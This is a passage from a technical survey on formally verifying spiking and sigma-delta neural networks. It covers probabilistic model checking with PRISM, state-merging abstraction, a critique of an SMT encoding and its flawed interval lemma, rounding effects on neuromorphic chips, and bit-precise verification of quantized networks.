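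For example, take a neuron with γ = 0.5 and a steady input of 0.6 that resets to zero after a spike. It never fires at a potential below 0.8, fires with probability 0.5 from 0.8 up to 1, and always fires at 1 or above. Its potential is 0.6 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 2, where it fires half the time. Otherwise the potential reaches 1.05 at step 3 and the neuron fires. The query

P=? [F≤2 spike]

asks for the probability of a spike within two steps, which is 0.5. Within three steps it is 1, and the average gap between spikes is 2.5 steps.

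Yao and colleagues use a longer table of probabilities and add two refractory stages. After a spike, the neuron can't fire for a set number of steps. It then fires with reduced probability for several more before returning to normal. Each neuron is a separate PRISM module, with variables for its potential, its stage, the steps left in that stage and whether it has just fired.

For a circuit of two mutually inhibiting neurons, PRISM took 372 milliseconds to compute a probability of 1.0 that neuron 2 eventually falls silent forever while neuron 1 keeps firing. The circuit must therefore favour neuron 1, because if the two neurons were identical, each could win with a probability of at most 0.5.

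Another property requires neuron 3, which receives spikes from neurons 1 and 2, to fire eventually if neuron 2 never fires and neuron 1 fires at least once. PRISM confirmed that this holds with probability 1. But the property would also hold if its condition never occurred, for instance because neuron 2 fired on every run, so a second query should check that the condition has a positive probability.

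Yao and colleagues want to use contracts to avoid building one large chain for the whole network. A contract states what a neuron guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Suppose each of three neurons in series responds to a spike within 5 steps with a probability of at least 0.98, whatever happened before. The series then responds within 15 steps with a probability of at least 0.98³, or about 0.94, and this can be proved by examining one neuron at a time. The condition "whatever happened before" is hard to satisfy because a neuron that has just fired ignores its input, so the contract has to allow for the refractory period. Despite the paper's title, the use of contracts is still only planned. PRISM doesn't support them directly, and Yao and colleagues write and check each property for the whole circuit.

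### Merging similar states

Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, reduce the number of states instead. A quotient abstraction merges states that behave alike. Merging potentials without regard to the weights would make a strong connection look the same as a weak one, so their tool, CogSpike, first rounds the weights to a coarse scale. Weights from −100 to 100 become whole numbers from −W to W:

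new weight = w·W/100, rounded to the nearest whole number;
new threshold = θ·W/100, rounded up.

With W = 3, the weights 100, 67, 33 and −50 become 3, 2, 1 and −2. In a chain of neurons with threshold 100 and weight 80, each neuron then has 7 levels of membrane potential instead of 121.

The table shows how many states each network can actually reach.

| Network | With refractory stages | Without them | With W = 3 |
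|---|---|---|---|
| 1 neuron | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Chain of 2 | 246 | 23 | 11 |
| Chain of 3 | 13,180 | 275 | 28 |
| Chain of 4 | 362,289 | 6,917 | 88 |
| Diamond of 5 | out of memory | 1,511 | 98 |

Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that the number of conceivable states falls about 17-fold per neuron, or 89,500-fold for a chain of four. The reduction is smaller among the states that the four-neuron chain can reach, from 6,917 to 88, or about 79-fold, because most conceivable states never occur in either model.

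The rounding can silence a neuron that should fire or make one fire when it shouldn't. A weight of 80 just reaches a threshold of 80, but after rounding the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron stays silent. Two weights of 50 fall short of a threshold of 120, but they become 2 each and the threshold becomes 4, so the neuron fires. For a neuron with m inputs, Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that rounding doesn't change whether it fires if the weighted input is more than 100m/(2W) below the threshold or at least 100(m/2 + 1)/W above it. With two inputs and W = 3, these margins are about 33 and 67.

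This guarantee covers a single step. Over several steps, rounding the leak can cause larger errors. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 100, a leak factor γ of 0.9 and a steady input of 33 reaches a potential of 113 at step 4. In the reduced model, the input is 1 and the threshold is 3, and the potential stays at 1 because ⌊0.9 × 1⌋ = 0. If the neuron fires only when its potential reaches the threshold, it never fires in the reduced model. The paper's condition for regular firing, an input above the threshold times (1 − γ), wrongly predicts regular firing here, since 1 is greater than 0.3.

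The reduced model is therefore not a relaxation, and a property proved for it may be false for the original network. There is also no bound on how far its probabilities may be from the true ones. The reduced model is still useful for finding suspicious cases to check in the full model. It also preserves one guarantee of the original, that a neuron eventually stops firing permanently once its input stops.

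### How quickly the states multiply

The table shows the maximum number of joint potentials for the two level counts in the chain example. Refractory stages and spikes in transit would multiply these numbers.

| Neurons | 121 levels each | 7 levels each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 7 |
| 4 | 214 million | 2,401 |
| 10 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 282 million |
| 20 | 4.5 × 10⁴¹ | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ |

A network usually reaches only a small share of these states, and PRISM can store many states compactly as decision diagrams. Even so, Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that PRISM, with a memory limit of 2 gigabytes, can handle chains of four neurons with refractory stages, or eight with W = 3. Kind 2 reached 20 neurons because it uses formulas to describe states instead of listing them.

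The smallest MNIST classifier that Seong and colleagues verified also has 20 neurons, 10 hidden and 10 output. But it has 784 inputs, and if each may spike or stay silent, there are 2^784 possible input patterns at every step. CogSpike's rounding doesn't help with such a network, because with 784 inputs and W = 3, its guarantee applies only when the input is more than 13,000 below the threshold. None of the model checking methods in this section has verified a trained image classifier, whereas the MILP method of Gupta and colleagues computed output ranges for a cruise controller with 100 hidden neurons.

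Model checking is better suited to small circuits that run continuously, such as a rhythm generator or a pair of neurons that choose between two actions. It handles feedback loops and unlimited time, and it can compute how likely a response is. Timed automata let each neuron have its own accumulation and refractory periods without a common time step for the whole network. They could also represent the time a spike takes to travel between neurons, but De Maria and colleagues treat spikes as instantaneous and leave this to future work.

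## Sigma-delta networks: the SMT encoding, its results and its bounds

An ordinary network processing video repeats almost the same calculation for every frame, even if little has moved. A sigma-delta network sends only changes, so a still picture requires almost no work. *Sigma-Delta Quantized Networks* (O'Connor and Welling, 2016) converted a 19-layer image classifier into such a network. It needed about 11 times less computation than the original on a video with a static background, and about four times less on one with more motion.

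Das encoded these networks for Z3 and published the method with Ansuman Banerjee and Swarup Kumar Mohalik in June 2025. A sigma-delta neuron, like a spiking neuron, stores values from one step to the next. In the networks that Das encoded, these values cancel out, so earlier frames have no effect on the current output. Verification therefore need not become harder with T in the way it does for spiking networks, and the problem is much easier than the reported run times suggest.

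### How a layer processes a frame

At each step, a layer does the following:

1. Round each incoming value to the nearest whole number.
2. Subtract the rounded value from the previous step. This difference is the delta, and only nonzero deltas need sending.
3. Multiply the deltas by the weights and add them up for each receiving neuron.
4. Add the result to the neuron's running sum, the sigma.
5. Apply ReLU to the running sum and pass the result to the next layer, which rounds it and continues in the same way.

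Das works through a network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons have weights (2, 5, −3) and (1, 2, 2), and the output neuron has weights (2, −3). The example omits biases and ReLU for simplicity. The first frame is (1.2, 0.2, 0.3), which rounds to (1, 0, 0).

| Step | Rounded input | Input deltas | Hidden sums | Hidden deltas | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
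| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 11, 5 | 9, 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 11, 5 | 0, 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 3, −1, 0 | 0, −2, 0 | 1, 1 | −10, −4 | −1 |
| 5 | 4, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0 | 13, 6 | 12, 5 | 8 |

The unrounded inputs change slightly between steps 2 and 3, but the rounded ones don't, so the network sends nothing and the output stays at 7. A majority vote over the five outputs also gives 7, the only value that occurs twice. Small enough input changes don't affect the network, because they are rounded away. At step 1, for example, changing every input by less than 0.2 has no effect.

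### The constraints

For each neuron and time step, the formula has variables for the neuron's value x, the rounded value r, the delta d, the running sum y and the output o after ReLU. Das numbers the constraints ξ0 to ξ5:

- start (ξ0): x, r and y are zero at step 0;
- rounding (ξ1): r(t) is x(t) rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up;
- delta (ξ2): d(t) = r(t) − r(t−1);
- sigma (ξ3): y(t) = y(t−1) + b + the weighted sum of the incoming deltas;
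- ReLU (ξ4): o(t) = ReLU(y(t));
- bounds (ξ5): y(t) lies between two precomputed limits.

The query adds the frame budget described earlier (at most ∆ frames, δ values per frame and ε per value) and the negation of the majority vote. The bounds are optional, and Das ran every experiment with and without them.

A reimplementation needs an extra constraint and a rounding rule that matches the program. The printed constraints never connect a hidden neuron's output o to the value x that the next layer rounds. This lets the solver assign any hidden values, so the formula also needs x(t) = o(t) for every hidden neuron. The rounding functions in Python and PyTorch round halves to the nearest even number, so they turn 2.5 into 2, while ξ1 turns it into 3. A solver can express ξ1 with an integer variable r and the condition r − 0.5 ≤ x < r + 0.5.

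### Why earlier frames have no effect

Let W be a layer's weights. Writing out ξ3 for steps 1 to t gives

y(t) = W·(r(1) − r(0)) + W·(r(2) − r(1)) + … + W·(r(t) − r(t−1)) + t·b.

Every rounded value except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Since r(0) is zero, this leaves

y(t) = W·r(t) + t·b.

Such a sum is called telescoping. In the example, the first hidden sum at step 5 is 2·4 + 5·1 − 3·0 = 13, which requires only the fifth frame. The same argument applies to each later layer, because its inputs also depend only on the current frame and the step number.

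O'Connor and Welling proved this property for their own network, whose neurons work slightly differently. Each neuron adds the unrounded changes in its input to a stored potential, sends the potential rounded to the nearest whole number, and keeps the remainder. The first input in the example takes the values 1.2, 3.2, 3.3, 2.9 and 4, so it changes by 1.2, 2, 0.1, −0.4 and 1.1. The neuron sends 1, 2, 0, 0 and 1, which are the deltas in the table.

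The measurements agree with the proof. A digit classifier processed MNIST images in the usual order and in an order that puts similar images next to each other. At one precision setting, the network needed about 243,000 operations per image in the usual order and 109,000 when similar images were adjacent, but its error was 2.3% in both cases. The previous image affects how many operations the network performs but not its answer.

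Changing one frame therefore changes the output only at that step. If the second frame in the example becomes all zeros, the outputs are 1, 0, 7, −1 and 8. The deltas at step 3 are then larger and restore the sums to their original values.

The frame budget changes only the input, so it doesn't cover deltas lost inside the network. Suppose the camera delivers the second frame correctly, but the delta message (2, 1, 0) never reaches the hidden layer. The outputs become 1, 1, 1, −7 and 2. From step 2 on, each is 6 too low, because no later message restores the delta missing from the sums.

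### A bias that grows with every step

The term t·b is suspicious because a neuron in an ordinary network adds its bias once, whereas Das's ξ3 adds it at every step. O'Connor and Welling point out that a sigma-delta network needs to add the bias only once, at the beginning, because the running sum then keeps it.

Suppose a neuron has one input of weight 1 and a bias of −1, and the input stays at 3. If the bias is added once, the running sum is 2 at every step. ξ3 adds the bias at every step, so the sum is 2, 1, 0, −1 and so on, and after ReLU the neuron outputs 0 from step 3 on. By the last of 32 frames, the bias has been added 32 times, and the same image can receive different labels at different positions in the sequence.

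Das doesn't explain the repeated bias or say whether the tested networks have biases. The encoding is correct for a network whose program also adds the bias repeatedly, but it would describe the wrong function for a network converted from an ordinary one. Running the program on the same frame several times in a row is a quick test, because the output stays constant if the program adds the bias only once. In that case, the formula should start y at b instead of zero and drop b from ξ3.

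Even with repeated biases, each step amounts to a separate feed-forward network with fixed biases, because the step number is known in advance. Earlier frames therefore don't affect its output.

### Only the budget and the vote connect the frames

Since a changed frame affects only its own vote, a simple count can often prove robustness. Suppose the original label has v votes and some other label has u. Changing a frame reduces the lead v − u by at most 2, by moving one vote from the original label to the other. Das counts a tie as robust, so the label can't change if it leads every other label by at least 2∆ votes.

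This check takes one run of the network on the original sequence and works for any δ and ε. If all frames vote for the same label, the sequence is robust to changes in up to half of them. None of Das's experiments changed more than half the frames.

If the lead is smaller, one can examine the frames separately. For each frame and each other label, a solver checks whether an allowed change to that frame can make it vote for that label. With 32 frames and ten labels, this takes at most 288 single-frame queries. For each rival label, one then counts how far ∆ changes can reduce the lead, starting with frames that can switch from the original label to the rival, which each reduce it by 2, followed by those that reduce it by 1. If no rival can get ahead, the property holds.

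The method is exact because δ and ε apply to each frame separately, and the number of queries grows only linearly with T. The method would have to be modified to limit the total number of changed pixels in the sequence, because the frames would then share that limit.

Black frames are even easier. There are about 108 million ways to black out up to ten of 32 frames. It is enough to compute 64 votes, one for each original frame and one for its black version, whereas plain enumeration would run the network on every combination.

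### The interval lemma and its correction

Das adds the bounds in ξ5 to narrow the solver's search. They come from a lemma about a layer whose inputs all lie between α and β. If S is the sum of a neuron's weights, the lemma states that

S·α + t·b ≤ y(t) ≤ S·β + t·b.

The lemma is false if some weights are negative. The first hidden neuron in the example has weights 2, 5 and −3, which sum to S = 4. The rounded inputs range from −1 to 4, so the lemma gives limits of −4 and 16, but the input (4, 4, −1) gives 8 + 20 + 3 = 31.

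An input with a negative weight contributes most when it is as small as possible, so the two kinds of weight need opposite limits. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The correct bounds are

P·α − N·β + t·b ≤ y(t) ≤ P·β − N·α + t·b.

Here P = 7 and N = 3, so the range is −19 to 31, and both ends are reachable. The limits α and β should also be rounded first, since an input of up to 2.6 can round to 3.

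The printed proof has two errors. It multiplies an inequality by the weights without reversing it for negative weights. It also derives the lowest possible sum at the next step from the highest possible sum at the current step. The induction is unnecessary because the correct bounds follow directly from the telescoped formula, y(t) = W·r(t) + t·b.

A false bound can cause a false proof. Suppose the property is that the first hidden neuron's sum stays below 20. The input (4, 4, −1) is a counterexample, but the false bound y ≤ 16 excludes it, so the solver returns unsat. A correct bound never changes the answer, because every real run of the network satisfies it. A sat answer remains valid even if the bound is wrong, because extra constraints can only remove solutions.

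The lemma's two bounds can also contradict each other. The output neuron has weights 2 and −3, so S = −1. If the hidden values lie between 0 and 13, the lemma requires the sum to be at least 0 and at most −13. No number satisfies both, so the solver would return unsat for every property. Trained networks almost always have neurons whose weights have a negative sum, yet Das found counterexamples with the bounds switched on. The program must therefore compute the bounds differently from the printed formula.

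### What Das measured

Das built image sequences from MNIST digits. Each sequence starts with a random image from a pool of 1,000, and each later frame is the image in the pool that differs least, pixel by pixel, from the frame before it. A sequence can therefore contain different digits that look alike, and its correct label is the digit that appears most often. Das trained separate networks for sequences of 4, 8, 16 and 32 frames, with accuracies from 92.3% to 94.8%. The dissertation doesn't give the number of layers or neurons in these networks, so the run times are hard to compare with those for other methods.

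Each setting used ten sequences and a time limit of one hour per query, on a machine with 128 GB of memory. In the first experiment, Das dropped whole frames and gave the budget as a percentage of the sequence, rounded to a whole number of frames. The table gives the verdicts reached with the bounds and the mean times without and with them. The third column assumes rounding to the nearest whole number.

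| Frames | Share dropped | Frames dropped | Robust | Not robust | Timeouts | Mean time without / with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 21 s / 21 s |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 84 s / 24 s |
| 4 | 30% | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 83 s / 24 s |
| 4 | 40% | 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 83 s / 24 s |
| 8 | 40% | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 343 s / 265 s |
| 16 | 40% | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 580 s / 342 s |
| 32 | 20% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 636 s / 542 s |
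| 32 | 30% | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3,271 s / 2,660 s |
| 32 | 40% | 13 | 0 | 2 | 8 | none settled / 3,097 s |

With 8 or 16 frames and up to 30% dropped, all ten sequences were robust. With 32 frames and 30% dropped, nine of the ten queries timed out without the bounds and eight with them.

Das describes a dropped frame as all zeros, but also sets δ and ε to 100%, which lets the solver replace the frame with any image. The frame's vote can then go to any label the network can produce, so the sequence is robust exactly when the vote lead is at least 2∆. On this reading, one run of the network would have settled every query in the table, including those that timed out.

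It also means that in six of the ten four-frame sequences, the winning label had at most two votes before anything changed. Six seems like a lot for sequences of similar images and a network with 92% accuracy. Comparing the reported verdicts with the original votes would be an easy way to check the program.

The second experiment limited how many values could change in each affected frame, and the third also limited the size of each change. Both were slower. In the third experiment, Das allowed changes to 20% of the frames and 25% of the values in each of them, and each value could change by up to 40% of the range. With four frames, all ten queries timed out without the bounds, and nine timed out with them. With eight frames, the solver proved eight sequences robust without the bounds, in an average of 3,500 seconds, and all ten with them, in an average of 2,622 seconds. With 16 or 32 frames,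 every query in this experiment timed out.

Counting votes might have settled many of these queries too. Twenty percent of 16 frames rounds to three, so a lead of six votes, such as 11 to 5, is enough for a proof.

The results are weak evidence for Das's conclusion that sigma-delta networks become more robust as sequences get longer. At a nominal drop rate of 40%, the number of non-robust sequences fell from seven to four when the length increased from four frames to eight, but rounding also reduced the actual share of dropped frames from 50% to 37.5%. Both numbers stayed the same with 16 frames. With 32 frames, the number of non-robust sequences fell to two, but eight checks timed out, and any of those could have missed a counterexample.

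### How much the bounds helped

Das reports that the bounds made the solver 1.0 to 3.5 times as fast, and that the advantage grows with longer sequences and more complex changes. But the three speed-ups above 1.7 times (the rows for 20%, 30% and 40% of four frames) all come from the simplest experiment with the shortest sequences.

The averages leave out timeouts, so those with and without the bounds can cover different sequences. With 32 frames and 30% dropped, the mean covers one query without the bounds and two with them. Das gives the speed-up as 1.2. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the means become 3,567 seconds without the bounds and 3,412 with them, and the ratio falls to 1.05.

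Some of the smaller speed-ups may be random variation. With eight frames, dropping 20% or 30% means dropping two frames after rounding, so the queries should be identical. The solver proved all ten sequences robust in both settings, but without the bounds it took an average of 166 seconds in one and 242 in the other. This difference is larger than most of the reported speed-ups.

The verdicts show no sign that the bounds removed real counterexamples. In every setting without timeouts, the numbers of robust and non-robust sequences were the same with and without the bounds. Where queries timed out, the solver found at least as many counterexamples with the bounds as without them. However, matching totals don't guarantee that each sequence got the same verdict. The solver also proved five more sequences robust with the bounds, and those proofs need repeating with the corrected limits.

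### Robust verdicts with nothing to prove

Ten percent of four frames is 0.4, which rounds to zero. A query with ∆ = 0 allows only the original sequence, so the answer is "robust" for any network.

The run times suggest that this happened. The third experiment combined a 10% share of four frames with 16 limits on how many values could change and by how much. All 16 settings averaged between 220 and 223 seconds, with or without the bounds. At 20%, or one frame, the averages ranged from about 490 seconds to more than 3,000. The limits made no difference at 10% because there was no frame to apply them to.

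Across the three experiments, 21 settings combine four frames with a 10% share. They account for 210 robust verdicts for each version of the encoding, and all of these verdicts are probably empty. The queries also show how much time the solver spends on the encoding itself. In the third experiment, the solver took more than three and a half minutes to confirm the network's answer on one unchanged sequence.

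To detect an empty budget, one can ask the solver for any allowed input that differs from the original, leaving the network out of the query. If the solver returns unsat, there is nothing to verify. Stating ∆ as a number of frames instead of a percentage avoids the problem.

### The proposal for PilotNet

PilotNet is a convolutional network that predicts a car's steering angle from dashboard camera images. Das proposes a way to verify a sigma-delta version of it, in which neurons hold back changes until they exceed a threshold. Because of the threshold, the deltas no longer cancel exactly, so the network can't be checked one frame at a time as described above.

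Encoding the whole network would produce a very large formula. Das therefore suggests abstraction refinement, which starts with a simplified network and restores detail only where necessary:

1. Choose one or more neurons near the output and cut their incoming connections. Treat their values as free variables within precomputed bounds, and remove any neurons that no longer affect the output.
2. Check the property on the simplified network. If the answer is unsat, the property also holds for the original, as with any relaxation.
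3. If the answer is sat, run the original network on the counterexample. If the violation is real, stop.
4. If it is a false alarm, restore some of the removed neurons and return to step 2.

Suppose a network's output is the difference between two intermediate values that are always equal, so the output is always 0. If both values lie between −2 and 2 and the simplified network treats them as independent, its output can be anywhere from −4 to 4. This range proves that the original output stays below 5. For a limit of 3, the solver would return a false alarm and have to restore the missing connection.

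The first step is sound only if the bounds on the free variables are correct, and those in the dissertation have gaps. One lemma states that a delta can't change sign if each input changes by less than the sending threshold. A two-step example refutes it. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the input is 1.8 and then 0.7. The neuron sends 1.8 and then −1.1. If the inputs change to 0.9 and 1.1, each moves by less than the threshold. The neuron now sends nothing at the first step, because 0.9 is below the threshold, and sends 1.1 at the second, so the second delta has changed sign. The proof accounts for how far the input can move, but not for the amount that the neuron has not yet sent.

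The proof of the bounds on the running sum also has a gap. For steps at which a neuron sends nothing, the proof derives a wider range than the lemma states, then treats the lemma's narrower range as proved because the wider one contains it.

The proposal has no published measurements, including verdicts and run times. Das writes that initial experiments made verification more manageable, but that few of them scaled to more complex networks. The worked example has 25 inputs and two small convolutional layers. Das leaves testing the method on the full network for future work.

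The full-size network in Lava's *PilotNet Sigma-Delta Neural Network (SDNN) Training*, a tutorial for Intel's open-source software for brain-inspired chips, has 43,117 neurons, including 9,900 inputs for a small colour image. Each layer learns its own sending threshold. On average, only about 3,700 neurons send anything in response to a frame, which saves the chip most of the work. This doesn't reduce the solver's work in the same way, because different frames activate different neurons and the formula has to include all of them. Sixteen frames would require nearly 690,000 neuron values, while Das's third experiment timed out on 16 frames of 784 pixels each.

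## What carries over to event-driven hardware

Most of the encodings so far describe a program that updates every neuron at every step, often with exact arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips, which run spiking and sigma-delta networks directly in hardware, are harder to encode because their neurons may hold back small changes, compute with low-precision integers, receive spikes after a delay, and handle events without a common clock.

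### What current chips compute

According to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, the neuron cores (up to 128) of its Loihi 2 research chip work asynchronously, but the whole chip advances in time steps, which can be shorter than 200 nanoseconds. A formula with one set of variables per step therefore suits it. A spike can carry an integer of up to 32 bits, although 8 bits are typical, and neurons multiply with fixed precision. A connection can delay a spike by up to 63 steps (*Spiking Neural Dedispersion*, 2026). Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues applied sigma-delta neurons to standard signal-processing tasks in *Efficient Video and Audio Processing with Loihi 2* (2023), and Brehove, Tumpa and colleagues converted conventional networks for the chip in *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025).

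SpiNNaker2 has 152 small processors per chip. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes the design as globally asynchronous and locally synchronous, meaning each part keeps its own clock. In *SpiNNaker2*, Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain that a processor handles incoming spikes as they arrive but updates its neurons at regular intervals. According to SpiNNaker2's *SNN API*, the interval is 1 millisecond by default in the chip's software. Potentials are 32-bit floating-point numbers, but the software rounds weights towards zero to whole numbers, so a weight of 0.6 becomes 0 unless the designer first scales up the weights and the threshold.

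These details can change a network's answers. In *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*, Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023) introduced NIR, an exchange format for spiking networks, and used it to run the same networks on several simulators and chips. A convolutional digit classifier scored between 95.4% and 98.5% on every platform tested. A recurrent network that reads Braille letters scored 95.0% in snnTorch, the software used to train it, but 85.0% on SpiNNaker2 and 48.6% on Loihi 2. A proof about the snnTorch version would therefore be little evidence of how the Loihi 2 version behaves. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to rounding, differences in the neuron equations, and chips that are not fully deterministic, but they did not measure each cause separately. They also rounded the weights after training, and accounting for rounding during training might recover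 some of the lost accuracy.

Even the leak γ depends on a software setting. The conversion to SpiNNaker2 can compute it as 1 − dt/τ or as exp(−dt/τ), where dt is the step length and τ is the neuron's time constant. If τ is two steps, γ is 0.5 in the first mode and about 0.607 in the second. The conversion also adjusts the threshold, so a constant input makes the neuron fire in both modes or in neither, but the timing differs. The LIF neuron from the first example, with an input of 0.6, fires at step 3 in the first mode and step 4 in the second.

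### How far a receiver's copy can drift

A sigma-delta neuron with a sending threshold θ sends nothing until its value has changed by at least θ, so the receiver may hold a slightly outdated copy. The size of the error depends on what the sender compares its value with. In this example, θ = 0.5 and both values start at 0.

| Step | True value | Error if the sender compares with the last value sent | Error if it compares with the previous step |
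|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0, after sending 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0, after sending 0.6 | 1.2 |

Let a(t) be the true value and c(t) the receiver's copy. A sender that remembers the last value sent computes a(t) − c(t−1). If the size of this difference is at least θ, it sends the difference and the copy becomes exact. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the error is the difference itself, which is smaller than θ. In both cases

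|a(t) − c(t)| < θ,

at every step and for any input. This is a derivation and not a published result, but it is short enough to check by hand.

The argument depends on the sender recording what it actually sent. If messages can carry only whole numbers, and the sender truncates each change of 1.6 to 1 but records it as 1.6, the copy falls behind by another 0.6 with every message. If the sender records 1 instead, the error stays below the larger of θ and 1. Lava, Intel's software for Loihi 2, received a related correction in October 2024. *Update of behaviour of Sigma Neuron Dynamic Process in fixed-point representation* (ccaccavella, 2024) added a neuron class that tracks the last activation sent and compensates for truncation errors. The old class remains available and users have to select the new one explicitly, so anyone relying on the bound should check which class the program uses.

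The first hidden neuron in Das's example has weights 2, 5 and −3. With θ = 0.5, the error in its sum is less than (2 + 5 + 3) × 0.5 = 5. A verifier for networks without memory can therefore check a single frame and add a free noise variable between −0.5 and 0.5 to each value sent. If the allowed inputs include every frame, one unsat answer applies to all time steps. The noise variables can take combinations that no real history produces, so a sat answer may be a false alarm.

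The error bound depends heavily on how the verifier handles the noise. The second hidden neuron has weights 1, 2 and 2, so the error in its sum is below 2.5. If the hidden neurons also have a sending threshold of 0.5, their copies at the output neuron can be off by up to 5.5 and 3. The output weights are 2 and −3, so intervals give a total error of up to 2 × 5.5 + 3 × 3 = 20. But both hidden neurons receive the same three inputs, so part of the error cancels. In terms of the input errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the output error is e₁ + 4e₂ − 12e₃ plus the noise from the hidden neurons, which is at most 8.5 + 2.5 = 11 in total. The calculation leaves out ReLU, as Das's example does. Linear bounds keep track of such shared inputs, so they are the better starting point for a deep network such as PilotNet.

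### What the leak bounds

A leak also gives a bound for all time. Suppose the weighted input of a LIF neuron lies between 0 and I at every step. If the potential left from the previous step is at most I/(1 − γ), the next potential is at most

γ·I/(1 − γ) + I = I/(1 − γ).

The potential starts at 0, and neither subtracting θ nor resetting to zero raises it, so p ≤ I/(1 − γ) at every step. This bound is also derived here, and it is closely related to the firing condition that De Maria and colleagues proved for their timed automata.

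For I = 0.6 and γ = 0.5 the bound is 1.2, which is above the threshold θ = 1, so the bound alone does not determine whether the neuron fires. A constant input of 0.6 makes it fire at step 3. If the input alternates between 0.6 and 0, the potential's successive peaks are 0.6, 0.75 and 0.788, approaching 0.8 and never reaching the threshold. Both input sequences satisfy the bound, so the solver still has to split cases on the spikes. The bound does give a finite range for the potential, which MILP constraints and relaxations need.

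The same argument works without time steps, because the potential only shrinks between events. If each event adds at most I and events arrive at least g time units apart, then p ≤ I/(1 − γ^g). For g = 2, the bound is 0.6/(1 − 0.25) = 0.8, which proves that the neuron in the alternating example never fires. A refractory period in the sending neuron guarantees such a gap if the receiver has only one input.

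Rounding can remove the bound on a neuron's potential. Intel's *Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Network with Lava* (2022) rounds the leak fraction 1 − γ to a multiple of 1/4096, so a fraction below 1/8192 becomes zero. The neuron then no longer leaks, and steady input can raise its potential without limit.

### Proofs for whole-number arithmetic

A property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on the chip. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example with the output ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), which must be at least 2.7. For x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. With six binary digits after the point and inputs rounded down, the output is 2.6875, which violates the requirement. (Sena and colleagues print 2.6867, which six binary digits can't represent.) Rounding the inputs to the nearest value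 instead gives 2.75, which meets it. The SMT formula must therefore encode the chip's rounding rule as well as its number of bits.

For a spiking neuron, rounding can remove a spike. The LIF neuron with γ = 0.5, θ = 1 and a constant input of 0.51 fires at step 6. Suppose a chip stores all values in units of 1/64 and rounds down. The threshold is then 64 units, and the input rounds from 32.64 units to 32.

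| Step | Exact potential | Potential on the chip, in units of 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.893 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.956 | 60 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 62 |
| 6 | 1.004, spike | 63 |

From then on, the chip halves 63 to 31 and adds 32, which gives 63 again, so the neuron never fires. A solver that works with real numbers would prove that the neuron fires within six steps, but the proof would be wrong for this chip.

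Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, avoid the mismatch by verifying the chip's arithmetic exactly. A quantized network stores its weights and values with only a few bits. Each neuron in their model performs three operations:

1. Multiply the whole-number inputs by the weights and add the bias.
2. Divide by a power of 2 and round down, which the hardware does by dropping the last bits.
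3. Replace negative results with 0 and results above a maximum with that maximum.

An SMT solver can represent these operations with bit-vectors, which are variables with a fixed number of bits. The solver can translate additions, multiplications and comparisons into a logic circuit and search for values of the individual bits. For the LIF neuron above, the constraint is p(t) = ⌊r(t−1)/2⌋ + 32, and the neuron spikes if p(t) ≥ 64. The solver then finds no spike, however many time steps the formula includes. Linear programming helps little here, because rounding turns each straight piece of the ReLU into a staircase with many steps.

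Henzinger and colleagues use interval bounds to reduce the solver's work. The bounds show which neurons can't reach zero or the maximum, so the formula can leave out those cases. They also show how many bits each sum needs. A third technique reuses multiplications. For example, if the formula already contains 3x, shifting that result one bit to the left gives 6x.

The test network was an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 6-bit numbers. In each query, every pixel could change by up to 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. The method settled 318 of 391 queries, while an earlier encoding with the same underlying solver settled 115. The median time for settled queries fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Without the interval analysis, the method settled only 107 queries, but without the reuse of multiplications it settled just two fewer than the full method. Larger changes remained difficult,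 and at 4 units it settled 54 of 97. These figures are optimistic for a spiking network, because the classifier has no memory, while a spiking network needs a copy of every neuron for each time step.

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is a class of problems that contains NP and that most researchers believe is larger. The proof encodes logical formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists" as networks. A formula with k "for all" variables becomes a network whose numbers have 2^k bits, but the network's description stays short because it states this length as an ordinary number. The property being verified may also combine the outputs bit by bit, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge is more than most real requirements need.

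The theorem therefore has little bearing on a chip with 8-bit weights and 24-bit potentials. Running the network on a proposed counterexample takes little time on such a chip, so the verification problem over a fixed number of steps remains in NP. The measured difference in time between exact and quantized verification is a more useful guide to the difficulty.

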